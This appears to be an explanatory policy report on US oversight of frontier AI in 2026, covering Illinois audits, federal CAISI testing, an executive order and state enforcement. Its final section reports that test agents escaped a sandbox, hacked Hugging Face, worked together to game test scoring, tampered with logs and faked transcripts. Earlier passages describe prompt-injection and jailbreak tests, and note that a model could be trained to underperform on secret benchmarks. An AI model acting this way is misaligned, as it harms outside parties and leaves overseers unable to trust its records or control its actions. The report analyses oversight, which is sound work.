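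No federal law yet requires such audits, so the agency has no obvious text to designate, although it must designate at least one under the act.

A qualifying federal standard could replace more state requirements in Illinois than in California, where it could replace only incident reporting. A developer would count as complying with the Illinois act "to the extent" that it met the federal standard. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* interprets this as covering the state duties that correspond to federal ones, which would include the audit. If Congress required incident reports but no audits, developers would still have to meet all of Illinois's requirements.

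### A weak framework, followed perfectly

In another invented example, a large developer makes four promises about hacking in its framework, and an auditor checks each of them.

| Promise | What the auditor finds | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| Test each new model on twenty break-in tasks before release | Logs show that the test ran a week before release | Yes |
| Hold back any model that completes more than fifteen | The model completed twelve | Yes |
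| Retest after any update the company considers significant | Managers reviewed five updates and considered none significant | Yes |
| Consult outside experts where appropriate | Managers decided that it was not appropriate | Yes |

The developer passes the audit. The auditor could object if the framework ignored one of the ten topics that the act lists, but the act sets no minimum standard for any of them, so the developer may lawfully choose fifteen break-ins as its limit. A customer has connected the model to a tool that runs commands on live machines, and that system can complete eighteen of the tasks. The developer never promised to test customers' systems, so the auditor has no reason to examine this one.

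The public would learn that the test took place and that the company kept to its limit. If the company had not redacted the numbers, outside experts could criticise a limit of fifteen as reckless, knowing the auditor had confirmed that the company followed it. Readers of a Californian framework know less, because nobody there has to check that a promised test happened. But the public would learn nothing from the audit about the customer's system, the one that can now break into networks.

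A developer with stricter commitments could fare worse in an audit. Suppose it promises to retest every month and to hold back any model that completes more than two tasks. Its model completes none, but the company misses the November retest. Its auditor might report a deviation, and the attorney general could seek a fine, even though its model is much safer than the other developer's. Audits therefore give developers another legal reason to promise little. Some companies already avoid the problem by keeping their commitments vague. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes one that begins "we may also solicit external expert input" and points out that nobody can meaningfully audit it.

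The ban on misleading statements may lead an auditor to look more closely at the actual danger. If the first developer had announced that its model posed no serious hacking risk, the auditor would have to compare that claim with the twelve completed tasks. The developer could defend the claim if it was made in good faith and was reasonable at the time. It could also avoid the comparison by saying little about the risk.

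The law's main limit is that a company could do everything in its framework, have an evaluator confirm it, and still release something risky. Scott Wisor of the advocacy group Secure AI, who helped shape the bill, acknowledged this to Dougherty. As a next step, Wisor would have outsiders judge the risks themselves and whether a model is ready for release.

### The dispute over the audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) states that people outside the leading AI companies cannot reliably check what those companies say about safety and security. A yearly audit partly addresses this problem by letting an outside auditor see the records behind a company's claims.

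The bill's sponsors argued mostly for the law as a whole. Representative Daniel Didech, who sponsored it in the House, cited an attack on a municipal water utility in which the attackers used AI. He also compared AI with cars, electricity and air travel, which governments made safer without banning them. Senator Mary Edly-Allen, the Senate sponsor, was unwilling to wait for Congress. In a statement from the Illinois Senate Democrats, she called for safeguards "before a preventable catastrophe occurs". These arguments support regulating AI but don't show that a compliance audit is the right tool. An audit would help prevent an attack like the one on the water utility only if the developer had promised a relevant safeguard and failed to provide it.

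Trade groups focused their opposition on the audit. In *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, Bos (2026) testified for NetChoice, a technology trade association, that companies would face fines for failing to hire auditors who did not yet exist. The bill required auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but Bos said none existed for the safety of frontier models and no body certified people to apply them. NetChoice wanted legislators to remove the audit, or at least to study its feasibility first. TechNet, another industry group, objected that private firms would make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards.

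Those objections would be stronger if the act required auditors to judge whether a model was safe. An auditor can use ordinary methods to check logs and dates and find out whether a company ran a promised test. The lack of standards matters more when the auditor has to decide whether the company ran the test properly, or whether a lapse was material. Two competent firms could disagree about both, and the act provides no way to settle the disagreement.

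The law that Pritzker signed omits two provisions that Bos criticized: a ban on releasing models that posed an "unreasonable" catastrophic risk, and a definition of child safety risk based on emotional distress. Without the ban, auditors have a clearer task, but they have no legal basis for objecting to a dangerous model that complies with a weak framework.

The NYU centre responds to the complaint about a lack of auditors by noting that developers and auditors have until 2028 to prepare. It also argues that the legal duty should itself create demand for auditors and standards. This prediction is plausible, but the act has no provision for postponing the audits if it is wrong.

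Bos argued that money spent on auditors would not go to safety research, and that audits would burden startups most. The testimony included no estimate of what an audit would cost. The concern about startups is weak, since only companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue need an audit.

In WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill*, Adam Kovacevich of the Chamber of Progress, whose partners include Google and Amazon, said companies would have to "expose sensitive systems to untested auditors". The act addresses this concern through its redactions, confidentiality terms and reading on company premises. It also exempts any auditors' working papers that reach the state from public records requests. These protections reduce the danger of a leak, but they also make it harder for anyone else to check the auditor's work.

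### Why Anthropic and OpenAI supported the bill

The two best-known American AI developers broke with the trade groups. Anthropic says it was the first AI lab to support SB 315. Cesar Fernandez, who runs its relations with state and local governments, told WIRED that the bill would help set "a baseline that every leading AI developer is expected to meet". A company that already publishes a framework and tests its models also has a commercial reason to want such a baseline, because it puts the same costs on rivals that do less.

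OpenAI wanted consistent rules across the country. Caitlin Niedermeyer of its global affairs team told an Illinois Senate committee in April that the federal government was well placed to lead on frontier safety, but that Illinois, California and New York could create "a de facto national direction of travel" by aligning their laws. Legislators estimate that the three states make up about 40 per cent of the American AI market. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes OpenAI's endorsement as a sudden change of position and reports that the company calls the approach "reverse federalism".

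On June 2, 2026, before Pritzker had signed the bill, OpenAI published a blueprint for federal law. As the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) summarises it, Congress would write the three states' laws into federal law and then preempt the states. OpenAI's support for a third, closely matching state law fits that plan, since it gives Congress a model to copy.

### Who will carry out the audits

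Illinois needs firms that can examine a company's records and also understand AI testing. Large accounting firms have long experience with records, while the groups that test models know the technology but may never have run a compliance audit. The act allows either to hire or contract people with the expertise it lacks.

Auditing standards are even less developed. According to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, published in October 2026, the only generally recognised framework for managing AI risk is the one released in 2023 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. It is voluntary and under revision. Because it is a guide to managing risk, an auditor would not be able to use it to decide how many releases to sample or how serious a lapse must be to count as material. Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's policy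 chief, founded the nonprofit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which helps set auditing standards but does not perform audits.

The Illinois agency could help by publishing guidance on what an adequate audit involves, as the NYU centre suggests. The act doesn't require this, and doesn't expressly empower the agency to make binding rules for auditors. Law firms have begun advising developers to prepare. Morrison Foerster recommends identifying possible auditors before 2028, and Levi and colleagues suggest a trial audit so that a company can find and fix problems before it has to publish them.

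Other states may supply some of what Illinois left out. Virginia's legislature has told a commission to study licensing for AI auditors, which could lead to a bill in early 2027. California has a more ambitious plan to certify verification organizations, which a California Assembly committee analysis calls "super-auditors" able to judge whether a system goes beyond minimum compliance. The scheme is voluntary for developers, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney.

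Illinois does not require auditors to be listed on California's new register of AI auditors, though a developer could choose one that is. The timing would be tight, because California's deadline for the first steps on the register is only a month before the Illinois audit requirement begins.

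## Federal testing by voluntary agreement

None of the three state laws gives a government office the right to test a model. The federal government tests frontier models, including some not yet available to the public, but only because their developers allow it. Several bills in Congress would make such tests mandatory.

### The Commerce Department's testing office

The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in November 2023 to help carry out President Biden's executive order on AI. In June 2025, after President Trump rescinded the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By November 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).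 Trump had told agencies to stop using the term "artificial intelligence".

CAISI relies on NIST's general authority to work with industry on measurement and standards rather than on a statute of its own. It takes its priorities from the commerce secretary and cannot require developers to hand over their models.

CAISI's predecessor announced the first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. CAISI has since renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026. The agreements allow CAISI to evaluate models before release and assess them again afterwards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations.

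Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with weakened safeguards or none. In the earlier help-desk example, the January test revealed little about what the model could do once someone got around its refusals. Testers can directly measure what the model can do if they have a version that does not refuse. To find out how well the safeguards work, they also need the version that customers get.

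The agreements allow testing in classified settings, and specialists from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, which CAISI convenes. The taskforce might be able to check whether a model's answers about nuclear weapons come close to government secrets, which a private auditor could not easily do.

ABC News reported that CAISI does this work on $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It called the office "tiny" and noted that staff had left. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired them within days. The replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since.

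### What CAISI has found and published

In December 2024 the AI Safety Institute and its British counterpart published a joint report on OpenAI's o1, which they had tested before its release. o1 solved 45 per cent of a set of hacking exercises, compared with 35 per cent for the best of the other models tested.

CAISI's September 2025 evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek came closer to assessing deployed systems. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so CAISI could run the models without the company's help. It compared three of them with four American models on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks).

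Some of the tests used AI agents, models that can take actions with software tools. CAISI planted malicious instructions where the agents would find them while working for a user. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents built on the American models. Some of the DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails or ran malware in the simulated environment. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's refusals, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

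CAISI later stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August 2026 members of Congress began asking why. By then, OpenAI had urged policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the industry, while others thought that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and money. Without published reports, outsiders have little chance of noticing if the findings change.

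The Congressional Research Service points out that the earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about the tests. CAISI can therefore stop publishing without breaking the agreements.

### From Mythos to an executive order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos and decided for itself to withhold it from the public because it considered the cybersecurity risk too great. TechTarget gives Mythos as an example of a model that can find and exploit software flaws on its own. Defenders can use the same ability to find and repair flaws before anyone attacks, so there was also a reason to give some organisations early access.

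*Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*, a newsletter article by binarybreakaway (2026), traces the administration's order on frontier models to this announcement. The White House planned to issue the order in May but called off the signing. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, the May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before its developer shared it with others, while some industry officials wanted 14 days. On June 2, Trump signed a version that set the limit at 30 days.

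Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (*Federal Register*, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary process. For a developer that chooses to take part, the process in the order works like this:

1. The developer asks the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model", meaning one with advanced hacking capabilities.
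2. The government assesses the model's hacking ability using classified benchmarks. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) are jointly responsible for developing these.
3. The NSA director decides whether the model is covered, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, other defence officials.
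4. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government work together to choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before the release to partners, and the order sets no minimum time between that release and the public one. Unless the detailed framework adds a minimum, a developer could release the model to the public a day after giving it to its partners.

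The order covers models only on the basis of their hacking ability. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall outside it, although the state laws treat both dangers as catastrophic risks. The order assigns no role to CAISI. It gives NIST's director only a consulting role, through the commerce secretary. The May draft had left the secretary out of the consultation.

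The order also provides that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Officials therefore cannot cite that section as authority for holding back a release, though the clause does not stop them from using a different law.

The Congressional Research Service identified several weaknesses in the order. Major developers may decline to take part, the definition of a covered model may be too narrow, and the review may be too short to find the risks. The order also provides no new money. If agencies collect sensitive details about models, the federal systems that hold those details become a more attractive target for hackers.

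### The export-control directive on Anthropic's models

By mid-June the administration had used a different law to issue an export-control directive on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. The Congressional Research Service says the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced hacking capabilities.

Export controls let the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends sensitive technology abroad or shares it with foreign nationals. They are meant to protect national security and foreign policy interests, so the government can use them without showing that a model is unsafe for ordinary users. They also don't depend on a developer's consent to testing. The federal government used this directive to take a model away from people who already had access, which no state office can do under the California, New York or Illinois laws.

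People who had welcomed Trump's earlier promises of light regulation criticised the directive, which came shortly after the order. In R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), Adam Thierer of the libertarian institute said that the administration's priorities had apparently shifted to "first and foremost taking down Anthropic", and worried about the treatment of companies out of political favour.

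*Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Politico report that some AI executives who had backed Trump's deregulation called the crackdown worse than anything Biden had proposed. It was at least less predictable. A developer could tell whether it had to report under the Biden order by comparing its training run with a published threshold, but had no similar way to tell in advance whether its model would be the subject of an export directive.

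The directive did not keep either line of models off the market permanently. In November Anthropic introduced new versions of both, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2.

### The framework that nobody published

Agencies finished the detailed framework for Executive Order 14409 by the August 1 deadline. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that a White House official confirmed this two days later but gave no details of the framework's contents. The benchmarks and the threshold for a covered model are classified. The White House did not publish the framework, although it is unclassified, according to Constantin's (2026) *The White House says its AI framework is done*. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

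There are good reasons to keep the benchmarks secret. A developer that knew the tasks could train its model to do badly on them to avoid being covered. A foreign government could learn from them which kinds of attack worry the NSA most. But neither reason applies to the framework's ordinary terms, such as whether an updated model needs a new review or how a developer can challenge a decision.

In September, a coalition of groups from the left and right asked the White House to release its AI framework. Members of Congress needed to see it because they were writing their own rules for frontier AI, according to ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). The coalition also argued that the public must be able to oversee a government that reviews such important technology.

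In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) objected on commercial grounds that the big companies had seen the rules, while developers of open-source models had largely been left out of the preview. A small developer might have to plan a release without knowing whether the government would want access to the model for a month first. It could ask, but large companies would have a head start in preparing staff and schedules.

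### Whether the process amounts to a licence

By October 13 the White House had not released the framework. In *The Many Open Questions*, written that day for the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) called the arrangement a "de facto AI model licensing system". The unanswered questions included which models it covered, who had access to the framework, and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters for Britain's AI Security Institute, which also tests frontier models before release.

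Law firms had already warned clients that the process might be less voluntary than it looked. The order provides no penalty for staying out, but Levi, Ridgway and colleagues thought companies that stayed out might be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts, getting federal cybersecurity help and becoming trusted partners (*New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, 2026). TechTarget also questioned whether developers that sell to federal agencies would be free to refuse. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) called the process "voluntary in form" but noted how much official machinery the order created.

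The administration can respond by citing the order's text, which disclaims any licensing requirement. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that on the day companies signed an accord with Trump in late September, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Even Levi and colleagues considered the order "comparatively light-touch" beside the European Union's binding rules.

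The administration is right as a matter of law. A licensing requirement makes it unlawful to act without permission, but a developer could ignore the order and still release its model lawfully. After what happened to Anthropic in June, though, a developer might doubt that it could refuse safely. If it skipped the review and then received an export directive, it would struggle to prove that the two were connected. Conner's phrase reasonably describes the pressure on such a company. It fits less well for a developer that has no federal contracts and can tell that its model is nowhere near the classified threshold.

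### The NSA's two roles

The NSA's unusual expertise in hacking makes it an obvious choice to test how well models can hack. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director has authority both to set the standard and to decide whether a model meets it, and that no outside expert can catch a mistake.

Suppose the benchmark consists mostly of attacks on office networks, and a new model is poor at these but excellent at attacking power station control systems. The NSA director would correctly find that the model fell below the threshold, and the error would be in the benchmark. The people who designed or approved the benchmark would be best placed to notice this. The developer might notice too, but it would have little reason to object to a decision that let it release the model sooner.

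Under the order, the Treasury and CISA share responsibility for the benchmarks, and the NSA director must consult other officials before deciding. This partly protects against one agency's blind spots. But all these officials serve the same president, and the order requires no review from outside the government.

Liu proposes giving the assessment work to federally funded research and development centers such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These independent organisations do research for government agencies and already have secure buildings and staff who understand AI and cybersecurity. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from AI developers. Federal officials would still make the final decision, as they do under FedRAMP, a programme in which outside assessors check cloud services before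 agencies use them.

Liu accepts that this would add time and cost, but considers both manageable because the centres already work for the Defense Department. That relationship also limits their independence. The NSA is part of the department, so a centre that found fault with the NSA's benchmark would be criticising part of its own sponsor. The proposal would deal with conflicts of interest involving AI companies better than conflicts within the government, but it would still improve on having no outside check.

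Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, since the order contains none. A bank or hospital that doesn't get early access to a powerful model currently has no standard for judging whether the decision was fair. A competitor with access may be able to fix its software first.

### The September accord and the October reporting demand

By September, OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. On September 29, Trump signed a voluntary accord at the White House with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) does not list Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, among the signatories.

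The companies promised to set up "robust internal controls", have an independent outside auditor assess whether they worked, and form a board committee to review the auditor's reports. They also said they would work to ensure that their AI tools did not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

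The accord's audit is more ambitious than the Illinois audit in one respect, since the auditor is supposed to judge whether the company's controls work rather than whether it kept its promises. If an AI agent escaped from a test environment even though the staff had followed every procedure, the company might pass the Illinois audit and fail the accord's. But Illinois requires the company to publish a version of the report, while under the accord the reports go to a committee of the company's own board.

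Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that about ten people would oversee it. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that it balanced regulation with the freedom needed to innovate, including in safety. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university, doubted that the public should trust self-policing so much. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. The signatories acknowledged that it might "make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. In November ABC News reported that the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies' compliance.

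In early October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force that coordinates federal AI policy and dealings with industry, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*. Days later Anthropic told the State Department that, during testing, one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form on the department's website. The department processed none of the applications, and the model did not break into any of the department's systems.

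The task force responded that AI companies must disclose and fix security incidents involving their models, as *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) first reported. It called this a national security obligation. Its statement did not specify any penalty or means of enforcement, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). A task force cannot create a legal duty just by announcing one, so the administration would need an existing statute to punish a company that did not disclose an incident.

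The demand could still bring in reports that the states would not receive. California's law would probably not have required Anthropic to report the visa applications, because they hurt nobody.

### After a model is in public use

The federal arrangements provide much less for models in use than for models awaiting release.

| Arrangement | What it provides for after public release | Who receives the results |
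|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | Further assessment by CAISI, with no published schedule | CAISI, other federal agencies and the developer |
| Executive Order 14409 | No testing that the order requires | Federal agencies, and developers and researchers "as appropriate" |
| September accord | An outside auditor's assessment of the company's controls | A committee of the company's board |
| October reporting demand | Disclosure and repair of security incidents | Federal officials |

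CAISI's agreements come closest to providing for the repeated testing that a changing system needs. In the help-desk example, CAISI could test the model in January and again after the March update, if the company shared both versions. It would be less likely to learn what the customer and the hospital had done with the model, because its agreements are only with developers.

If CAISI did test the system in June and found that it could now complete seven of the break-in tasks, CAISI could tell the company and other federal agencies, but it could not order the company to change anything. The Commerce Department might be able to restrict foreign access through export controls, but these would be a poor way to protect an American hospital already using the system.

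Executive Order 14409 offers users some indirect protection. It directs the Treasury to form a clearinghouse where the government, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute fixes. This could make the hospital's network harder to break into, but the hospital would not learn from it whether its AI system was safe.

States have no right under these arrangements to see the federal results. The order allows agencies to share assessments with developers and researchers but doesn't mention state regulators. It refers to state and local authorities only as possible users of cybersecurity tools, including covered models. Illinois's emergency agency might use a covered model to protect its computers without learning what the NSA found when it tested the model. Some state officials hold federal security clearances, so secrecy alone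 doesn't necessarily prevent sharing, but the order doesn't set up a way to share results with them.

State law can fill only part of this gap. A developer might disclose in its transparency report that CAISI had tested a model, but it could not lawfully publish classified results. The developer could also invoke California's exemption for federal contracts if its agreement with CAISI required it to keep a finding confidential. New York's new office could try to write a rule requiring developers to send it the unclassified results of federal tests.

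## The July 2026 OpenAI incident: who investigated and who acted

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs an online platform for sharing AI models and data. The break-in tested what state and federal oversight could do after something had gone wrong. California's SB 53 had been in force for six months, and OpenAI had agreed to let CAISI test its models. New York's and Illinois's laws had not yet taken effect, and federal agencies were still designing the voluntary review that Trump had ordered in June.

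### How the attack came to light

OpenAI was measuring how well some of its models could hack, and had switched off the safeguards that normally stop them. The agents were supposed to stay in an isolated test environment but reached the internet. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16, and OpenAI announced on July 21 that its agents were responsible. Hugging Face logged about 17,600 actions by the attackers between July 9 and July 13, according to EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026).

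OpenAI acknowledged that it had already detected irregular activity in May, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. California alleges that in May and June the company's agents also uploaded thousands of packages to RubyGems, a public library of software, and made about 17,000 edits to the website DseWiki.

No regulator or outside assessor discovered the attack. The victim did, and an organisation with weaker security might have missed it.

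### OpenAI's inquiry and the outsiders it invited

OpenAI investigated first. It owned the systems, so it needed no one's permission and could read all of its logs. In August it said it was isolating its tests more strictly, restricting their internet access and spending more on monitoring (Holtzclaw, 2026, *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI*). It also paused some internal work on an upcoming model, Astra, until it had stronger security controls (Fortune, 2026). SB 53 did not require anyone outside the company to check whether these measures worked.

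OpenAI then let in three outside researchers. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the third, Ryan Greenblatt, came from Redwood Research, which studies AI risk. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises, according to beSpacific (2026), which reposted the opening of their report. METR took no payment and published the report on August 26.

The researchers found that about 1,200 agents had used a message board OpenAI had not approved, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had said the agents were looking for answers to the hacking test. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the researchers concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the test was scored. Hiding the answers more carefully would therefore not have removed the agents' motive. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation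 of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that the agents worked together for days on ways to make the scoring system accept cheating, and tried to tamper with logs.

According to noze, 7 per cent of the transcripts the researchers examined contained faked material. Anyone who relies on a developer's records could therefore be misled. An Illinois auditor who checked only a test's logs, for example, could confirm that the test took place but still get a false picture of what the model did.

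Mission Local reports that OpenAI allowed the researchers to examine only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, which excluded the irregular activity in May. Greenblatt says the inquiry covered only July 7 to July 13. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how well the company had investigated and fixed the problem. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that the report was good but left open "what OpenAI knew and when the company knew it". A later outside review, which METR published in October, found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring.

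### Whether OpenAI owed California a report

At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require a death, an injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, and there were no reports of any of these.

It is less clear whether the incident fits the fourth kind, a model's deception of its developer. The law excludes deception only when it occurs in an evaluation designed to provoke it, and OpenAI had designed this one to measure hacking. KQED describes the exclusion more broadly, as covering safety evaluations like OpenAI's. If agents faked records that OpenAI's staff relied on, the company may have had to report it. The state would still have had to show that the deception revealed a materially higher risk of mass casualties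 or a billion dollars of damage, and OpenAI could reply that the agents were only trying to cheat on a test.

Snow spoke 16 days before METR published its evidence of faked transcripts. The emergency office could not have looked for that evidence itself, because it had no power under SB 53 to demand the logs. It had to judge the incident from what OpenAI and others chose to tell it.

Public statements from both sides leave it unclear whether OpenAI filed a report anyway. KQED notes that OpenAI told Bloomberg it had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, which could include the emergency office. SB 53 keeps incident reports out of public records, so outsiders cannot check. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, complained that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

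State Senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local that the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the incident. The bill would have required yearly outside audits starting in January 2026, so an auditor might have been examining OpenAI's testing by the summer, though possibly too late to prevent the incident. Newsom's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated". The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI, whose leaders had opposed SB 1047, now wants the state to strengthen SB 53.

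### Laws that depend on deployment

OpenAI had not deployed the agents. Only its own staff were using them, and at least one of the models behind them had not been released. Duties that begin with a release therefore did not cover the incident. Under SB 53, OpenAI owed no transparency report for a model it was still testing. The federal order's review would not have helped either, even if it had been running, because it gives the government time with a model before the developer shares it with others, and these agents harmed an outside company before OpenAI had shared the new model with anyone.

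SB 53 partly covers models that a company uses only internally, through safety frameworks and regular risk summaries. Incident reports must also state whether internal use was involved, according to the text of the law on Counsel Stack. The agents' internal status therefore did not exempt the hack from the reporting rule. If the same agents had disabled a hospital's computers and a patient had died, OpenAI would have had to report it, whether or not the model had been released.

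California could fix the reporting rule without changing how it treats deployment, for example by requiring developers to report whenever a model enters someone else's computer system without permission. That would cover the Hugging Face attack without any argument over injuries or deception. The drawback is the number of reports. OpenAI has told the attorney general's office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and some of those events may have been trivial. A spokesperson for the emergency office told Mission Local that SB 53 is not intended to capture every security breach at an AI company.

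But even with a better reporting rule, the state would only learn of an attack afterwards. To prevent one, somebody has to check the test environment before the developer runs a dangerous model in it. Neither SB 53 nor the federal order assigns that check to anyone outside the company.

### What federal agencies could do

CAISI's agreement with OpenAI was voluntary, so any part CAISI took in the response would have depended on the company's cooperation. In early August, the White House was also seeking voluntary commitments on the same day that a group of state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its evidence, according to Park in the news site Forkast. Members of Congress asked OpenAI for important records and got little, Mission Local reports.

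Federal prosecutors have stronger powers, because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to break into computers. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, told KQED that the attack would probably have led to an indictment or sanctions if a foreign state had carried it out. Prosecutors would find OpenAI harder to charge, because the act's main offences require someone to break in knowingly or intentionally, and OpenAI had told the agents to hack within a test, not to attack another company.

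### The attorneys general

Early in August, 15 state attorneys general, all Republicans, ordered OpenAI to preserve everything relating "in any way" to the intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). They relied on consumer protection and data privacy laws, so they did not need an AI law. A letter like this does not entitle a state to see the evidence, but a company that destroys evidence after receiving one risks punishment in a later lawsuit. Alabama went further on August 24, when its attorney general's office announced a subpoena, a legal demand for information, in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

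California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena at the end of the month. Bonta also had leverage over OpenAI from an earlier agreement. When the company restructured in 2025, it made binding security commitments to him, including an internal committee to review each model's safety, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

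In the state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta says that OpenAI responded to the subpoena with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI did disclose that there had been more than 80 incidents, far more than the one METR examined, but it did not provide the logs and transcripts that would show how serious each one was.

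### California's case against OpenAI

Bonta filed the complaint against the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16. Its title page cites two general California statutes, the Unfair Competition Law and a section of the Civil Code on public nuisance. The title page does not cite SB 53.

The Unfair Competition Law prohibits business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight, while it broke internal policies and missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. To win on this point, the state needs evidence of what OpenAI's staff knew before July 9, which METR had agreed not to investigate.

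A public nuisance unreasonably harms or endangers the community, as opposed to a single neighbour. The attack on Hugging Face harmed one company, so the state has to show a wider danger. Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing threatens anyone who relies on an internet-connected computer, and that the public should not have to pay to protect itself. OpenAI could answer that it has strengthened its safeguards since August and that there is no longer a nuisance to stop. The state can point to other incidents identified since the attack, including unauthorised access to foreign government databases that held health information.

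Both theories depend on the conduct of people at OpenAI. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because the company chose to test models it knew to be dangerous, with their protections removed, in an environment with known weaknesses. If a court accepts this, the state does not need to prove that anyone at OpenAI wanted the attack or to decide whether software can intend anything.

The state asks for several remedies:

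- an order requiring OpenAI to end the alleged nuisance and change how it develops and tests models;
- the return of money to people who lost it, or the surrender of profits from the unlawful practices;
- a civil penalty of $2,500 for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law.

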